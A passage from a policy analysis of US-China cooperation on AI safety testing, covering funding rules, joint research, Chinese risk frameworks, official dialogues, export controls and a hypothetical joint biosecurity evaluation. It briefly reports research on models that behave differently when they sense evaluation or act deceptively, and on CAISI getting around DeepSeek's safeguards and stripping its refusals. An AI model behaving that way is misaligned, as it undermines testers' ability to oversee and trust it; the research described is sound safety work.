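Chinese outlets often relay Western writing on AI safety without its hostile passages about China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese coverage of four essays in which US-China competition was a central theme, and found that only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The rate was 60% for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might develop, and 18% for Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*.

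These percentages alone don't prove self-censorship, because a short summary has to leave things out. Some changes are harder to explain that way. A Chinese headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities", and another outlet's timeline of *AI 2027* removed everything about China. It is unclear whether the writers, their editors or officials made these choices.

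The cuts may help AI safety by giving Chinese readers the technical argument without the politics that would make it suspect. But they also mean that a Chinese scientist may not know what a potential funder has written about her government until a reviewer at her university finds the original.

First-hand accounts from people who run AI safety projects with China would be better evidence, but hardly any of these people seem to have written publicly about money they turned down, invitations that never came or names they left off a report. Such accounts could harm the Chinese partners they describe, so the lack of them doesn't mean that these things are rare.

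### How organisations adapt

A Chinese safety group's legal form affects which foreign money it can take. A registered nonprofit must report its international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. A group registered as a company seems to be exempt from these requirements, but it can't be the Chinese partner in a temporary activity, the usual route for a foreign grant. A foreign company could pay it for research instead, but this would look much like the consulting that the Ministry of State Security warns about.

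Money raised in China avoids most of the problems of foreign funding. The Center says recent rules have made it somewhat easier for registered nonprofits to raise funds at home. But Chinese donors may not want to pay for research into dangers that the national standards leave out.

Concordia AI does some of its international work outside mainland China. In 2025 its chief executive, Brian Tse, and its head of international governance, Kwan Yee Ng, attended a conference in Singapore and contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin served on the drafting committee. The document is named after the host city, which probably makes it easier for a Chinese academic to sign than a document named after an American foundation. The newsletter that reports this doesn't mention Concordia AI's legal form or who paid for the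 trip.

Partners could also each pay for their own staff, computing and publications. No foreign money would then need to enter China, though the Chinese side would need its own budget. The Tsinghua centre and Brookings have divided some of the work from their talks in a similar way. They have published joint interim reports, but each has also issued three reports of its own on AI terms.

The German Marshall Fund finds that some overseas NGOs have instead shifted increasingly toward studying China's role abroad, partly because of government pressure. An AI safety group could make a similar move, since Beijing promotes help with AI for developing countries and held a workshop for 35 of them at Tsinghua in May 2025. Testing how models behave in those countries' languages would suit that priority, but it wouldn't replace research on biological weapons.

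### The American foundation in the invented project

The foundation's grant goes through the university's account, and the police filing names both American bodies. Even so, the project resembles the activity described in the January 2026 warning in several ways. A foreign group offers money to a Chinese institution for academic cooperation in biology, and some of the results go abroad. The important difference is that the project collects no biological samples or genetic data. The agreement should state this on its first page, where a worried administrator will see it.

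The foundation should disclose its role. The ministry's stories are about disguise, so an undisclosed funder would look much worse than a disclosed one. The two research teams can put their names on the joint paper and thank the foundation in the acknowledgements. The foundation doesn't need its logo on the slides or its name in the project's title.

A foreign funder should also tell the university about its other work before anyone signs. If it pays for American groups that campaign for tighter chip controls on China, a Chinese reviewer will probably find out and could easily link the grant to that campaign. The university might refuse the grant once it knows, but that would be much better for the lecturer than a refusal halfway through, when she would have to explain why she hadn't known.

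The ministry has warned about paid research assignments, so the university should pay the virologists its normal rate for the hours they work. An unusually generous fee could look like an inducement. The partners should also avoid adding a questionnaire about safety practices at Chinese AI companies. It might produce useful information, but it would put a foreign-funded survey inside a biology project.

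The project would look less like an attack on Chinese AI if the partners also tested an American open-weight model with the same 300 questions. This would take more computing and grading time, but the laboratory could run the model itself without a relay service. Readers would also learn whether the Chinese model was unusual.

If the dean still objects to the grant, the foundation could fund only the nonprofit, and the university could pay for its own share. The laboratory would have to find money for computing and the virologists' time, and might write 40 Chinese questions instead of 100. The university should still file the project with the police.

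## What Chinese and American researchers have shared in practice

Chinese and American scientists write AI safety papers together, and laboratories in both countries publish test results. But there seems to be no public example of a mainland laboratory and an American nonprofit exchanging private questions and raw outputs to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which people work together, from coordination, in which they work separately toward the same goal. The joint tests by the American and British institutes were collaboration. Apart from joint papers, most exchanges between China and the United States on AI safety have been coordination at best.

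### Joint papers

Bucknall and colleagues recorded where the foreign co-authors on AI safety papers from American organisations worked. China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and remained so until the end of the data. However, a large majority of American AI safety research had no foreign co-author, so China leads within a fairly small group of papers.

The method counts a paper with American, Chinese and British authors twice, once for China and once for Britain. It classifies authors by where they work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. It also can't show what the authors sent each other, and many joint papers may have needed nothing more sensitive than a shared draft.

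The biggest problem with the figures is that they end before China revised the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 and the state secrets law in 2024. The researchers left out those two years because the data were incomplete. The figures show that cooperation was normal under the older rules, but not whether it has continued under the newer ones.

No newer count using the same method seems to exist. One 2025 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China lists ten recent technical papers, mostly from Chinese universities, and names an American institution for only one. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the newsletter shortens some lists of institutions and its papers are chosen for their interest. But it fits the older finding that most safety research stays within one country.

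The one paper with an American institution came from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University. It tested methods for making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge and found that many only suppress it, so the knowledge can return after a little retraining. This matters to anyone who relies on unlearning to make an open-weight model safe. But the Chinese partner was in Hong Kong, where most of the mainland's rules on data and foreign NGOs don't apply, although Hong Kong has had its own state secrets offences since 2024.

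Mainland researchers have also written about policy with foreigners. Yawen Duan of Concordia AI co-wrote a 2025 paper on the minimum safeguards that companies should have before they let AI systems do much of their AI development. Scientists can draft such a paper by video call, and it contains no dangerous material.

### What Chinese laboratories publish about their own tests

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which proposes how developers should identify and limit severe risks. The laboratory then applied it in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

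Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and limits on its release, while one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or released further. The laboratory found that none of the models it tested crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry, and said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed work on how an attacker might use the models.

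A state-backed laboratory published this result, so secrecy review and concern for the reputation of Chinese AI don't stop every unwelcome finding. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers removed anything before publication.

A February 2026 update covered five areas and left out biology and chemistry. The omission may simply reflect the update's new focus on AI agents, which act with less supervision. Still, foreign testers who want to compare results on pathogens will find little they can use in the latest version.

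Concordia AI launched its own monitoring platform in November 2025. It tests about 50 Chinese and foreign models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and combines how capable each model is with how well its safeguards work. A small organisation can do this without the developers' help because the platform uses existing tests and models that are already available.

Universities also publish useful methods. The Fudan University team that studied whether models behave better during tests put them in situations that hinted, openly or subtly, that they were being evaluated, then read their written reasoning for signs that they had noticed. More capable models were more likely to change their behaviour. American testers face the same problem and could adopt the method from the paper without permission from anyone in China. A team including researchers from Peking University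 published a way of training models to check their own reasoning for deception, along with tests covering five kinds of deception. The team reported that the training cut deceptive behaviour by 43.8% on its own measure.

Companies have published less about severe risks. DeepSeek's September 2025 *Nature* article on its R1 model included safety results, but most concerned harmful content rather than whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024, and better with DeepSeek's filters added. Singer and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments, which don't oblige them to show foreigners their tests.

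Chinese laboratories share scores and general methods fairly freely. They publish some test questions, mainly when the subject isn't hazardous. They rarely if ever publish models' full answers to dangerous questions, or the failed attempts and unwritten tricks that another tester would want. The same is true of American developers, so secrecy about pathogen questions is not by itself evidence of Chinese legal pressure.

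### Testing Chinese models without Chinese help

Government institutes in the United States and Britain can test a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, which shows what information the model contains and what an attacker could get from it by doing the same. The developer doesn't see the test questions, and no Chinese partner has to get export approval.

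In an earlier evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8%.

Such figures describe the model without the filters that DeepSeek places around its chatbot, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers. That is the right test for someone worried about criminals who run the model themselves, but it provides little evidence of what an ordinary user of DeepSeek's app would see.

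Independent testing can't cover models whose weights stay private, such as some of Alibaba's strongest. It also usually comes too late to influence a release, and even the early tests of Kimi K3 were only partial.

Outsiders also can't learn much about how a developer made its decisions. They can't see whether it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, or whether its staff found a problem before release and ignored it. They may underestimate a model if they don't know the developer's best prompts and settings, which they could learn from the company's engineers in a few hours but not from the weights alone.

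Chinese developers have reasons not to spend a few hours helping CAISI evaluate their models. When CAISI published its 2025 findings, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An engineer who had helped CAISI get an accurate result would also have helped her company's critics. That risk would deter many companies even if Chinese law allowed their engineers to talk to CAISI.

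### CnAISDA as an official channel

CnAISDA, which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, offers an officially approved way to talk to foreigners. According to Singer and colleagues, it brings together universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research bodies under the industry ministry. One of the ministry's bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a surprising member because it has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

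The people involved matter more than the list of institutions. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, though its website doesn't name her. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also runs a separate AI safety institute in Beijing, which seems to test Chinese models.

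Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but nobody has explained publicly which department provided it. Singer and colleagues think it might have been the state planning body. In mid-2025 the association had no staff, research teams or budget of its own that they could identify. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English, which suggests that it was meant for foreigners.

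A body like CnAISDA can talk to foreigners more safely than a single professor can. A professor who writes to an American institute has to persuade her university that the contact is harmless, and she is the obvious person to blame if it goes wrong. If CnAISDA arranges the same meeting, more senior people have already accepted the purpose and the guest list, and a department head who approves her attendance can point to their decision. She is also less likely to look like someone a foreign group has singled out, which is the pattern the Ministry of State Security warns about.

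Chinese scientists can also cite CnAISDA's launch document, which calls for safety institutes around the world to share their best practices and for countries to exchange safety research and technical tools. But the document doesn't give them legal permission to disclose secrets at CnAISDA meetings or to share restricted technology without a licence.

Official backing also has drawbacks. Participants may feel that they speak for China and so keep to agreed positions. Often the most useful thing a tester can tell a colleague is that a test failed, but few people would want to say that for the first time in front of a former vice minister. The association didn't test models itself, so it could introduce foreigners to its members' laboratories but had no raw outputs to give them. Senior members can still be blunt. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao warned that "if we don't do anything, we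 are going to be eliminated" by AI.

The United States is also a difficult partner for CnAISDA. In 2025 Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with it, because of doubts about technical cooperation with China and uncertainty over CAISI's future. A government dialogue that began in 2026 could increase that interest.

### The government dialogue since September 2026

The two governments had talked about AI before. Bucknall and colleagues mention a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By May 2025 the talks might have stalled, according to AI Safety in China.

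Talks between Chinese and US officials on AI resumed in New York in September 2026. Days before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side in trade negotiations. Chinese state media called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive" and presented them as part of trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

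Trump and Xi then agreed to a regular dialogue and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry described its purpose as exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits", according to The Straits Times. This wording leaves unclear whether the dialogue will cover model testing.

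On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides hoped to trade best practices for testing and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

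The main result Bessent announced concerned weapons, not testing. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work or be checked, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

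The two sides set the next round for 27 November and used their trade talks to prepare for it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or produced anything on testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far the dialogue has not changed the rules for scientists. Neither government has announced an exemption, a list of approved laboratories or an agreed form for exchanging test results. Trade officials lead the talks, but a Chinese laboratory needs decisions from its university, the secrecy offices, the police and several ministries.

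The dialogue may still help indirectly. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in official media, suggests that the two countries could use it to improve risk assessment and make conditions for research exchange more predictable. A professor could attach the commentary to her application for a joint project. A reviewer would find it harder to call AI safety a hostile foreign agenda after China's president had asked the Americans to cooperate on it. But the reviewer could also say that the governments now have their own channel, and that professors should leave the subject to them.

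A laboratory might discover that a public model gives good instructions for making a weapon. The governments don't seem to have said whether such a finding counts as an "incident" for the incident channel, or who would receive the report. If it does count, officials might want to send it through the channel themselves, and the laboratory might have to wait before telling its American partner.

### Do Chinese rules explain the thin record?

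American law also limits what researchers can share. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since March 2025. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or unpublished technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which officials often refuse. The department had also listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, although Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

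A separate US rule, in force since April 2025, stops Americans from giving Chinese organisations access to large sets of sensitive personal data, such as genetic records, through many kinds of commercial deal. This would rarely affect a set of test questions, so restrictions on computing are more relevant. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according to AsiaOne. Singer and colleagues also mention proposed legislation to restrict joint AI research with China, which could make American universities cautious even if it never passes.

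American export controls generally don't cover published information or "fundamental research", which means research that scientists intend to publish and share widely. They also mainly restrict what leaves the United States. They can therefore explain why an American nonprofit doesn't send its private questions abroad, but not why a Chinese laboratory doesn't send its raw outputs to California, which Chinese law and politics explain better.

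Company secrecy also explains why some results aren't shared. A developer's unpublished test results can reveal how it trained its model, what its next product can do and where its safeguards fail. American companies protect this information too, and few would give it to a Chinese competitor. But company secrecy doesn't explain why a university would not share its results from testing a model that anyone can download.

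Testing priorities may limit sharing more than either government's rules on secrets. China's national standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks in particular fields of use. Companies must submit their keyword lists and test sets when they register a service with regulators, according to AI Safety in China. Much of China's testing therefore checks whether a chatbot says something politically unacceptable. American biosecurity testers have little use for those results, and a Chinese company would be unwise to send its list of forbidden political terms abroad.

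Different priorities can't be the whole explanation, however, because Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and several universities do study the dangers that worry American testers. A mixture of law and distrust on both sides seems more likely to be the obstacle for these groups. The public record doesn't show how much each contributes, because nobody publishes a list of the projects that lawyers or deans stopped.

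### Cooperation with Singapore and Britain

Comparing partners helps a little in identifying what limits cooperation. Most Chinese rules apply equally to partners from Singapore, Britain and the United States, so if Chinese scientists share much more with Singaporeans than with Americans, the difference probably comes from American restrictions or US-China rivalry.

Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They don't describe what the two sides exchanged, which may have been only a method or a set of harmless prompts. Still, this is closer to joint testing than anything known between mainland and American institutions, and the United States has listed the academy.

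Britain's contact with China on AI has mostly been through official talks. Its AI institute has contacted Chinese organisations, and the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025. An arms control official from the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, which also included the state planning body, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. This group is more promising for discussing test materials than trade negotiators would be, because several of these bodies write the rules that a joint project would have to follow.

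The Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned "practical cooperation" but named no project. A few days earlier, China's ambassador had complained that some people in Britain were applying the idea of national security too broadly. MI5's later warning about a Chinese research funder will have made British universities more careful, for reasons that have little to do with US law.

China didn't take part in the multinational test of AI agents described at the start, though Singapore and Britain did. The United States didn't take part either, so American export law can't have been the direct reason for China's absence. But the US chaired the network of safety institutes when it began, which may have affected who was invited, and Beijing may not have wanted to join a network it hadn't helped design.

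On this evidence, relations with Washington make cooperation harder, but it isn't easy for other countries either. Singapore seems to have got somewhat further than the United States, and Britain perhaps a little further, but neither has published a joint test for dangerous biological knowledge with a mainland laboratory.

### American checks on the invented project

The nonprofit in the hypothetical project must follow American rules when it sends its 200 questions to Beijing, so it should first check whether the university, the laboratory or any of the virologists' other employers is on the Entity List. If the partner were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit would probably need a licence to send unpublished questions, but could still share published ones.

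US export controls cover unpublished technology for producing certain pathogens, even for an unlisted university. Most questions about laboratory troubleshooting probably don't involve such technology, but the nonprofit should ask an export lawyer to read the most detailed ones. It might replace a few with questions based on published papers.

The American exemption for fundamental research depends on an intention to publish, but the partners plan to keep their questions private because the questions are hazardous. The confidentiality terms that would reassure Chinese officials under the Export Control Law could therefore weaken the partners' claim to the exemption. The joint paper and its general methods would still qualify, so the agreement should list what the partners will publish separately from what they will protect.

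The nonprofit should also reconsider giving the laboratory a login to rented servers. The November restrictions were aimed at Chinese organisations that rent advanced chips abroad, and they may not cover a small academic test on a server in California. If the laboratory can run the model on its own computers in Beijing, neither side needs to determine whether the restrictions apply to rented servers.
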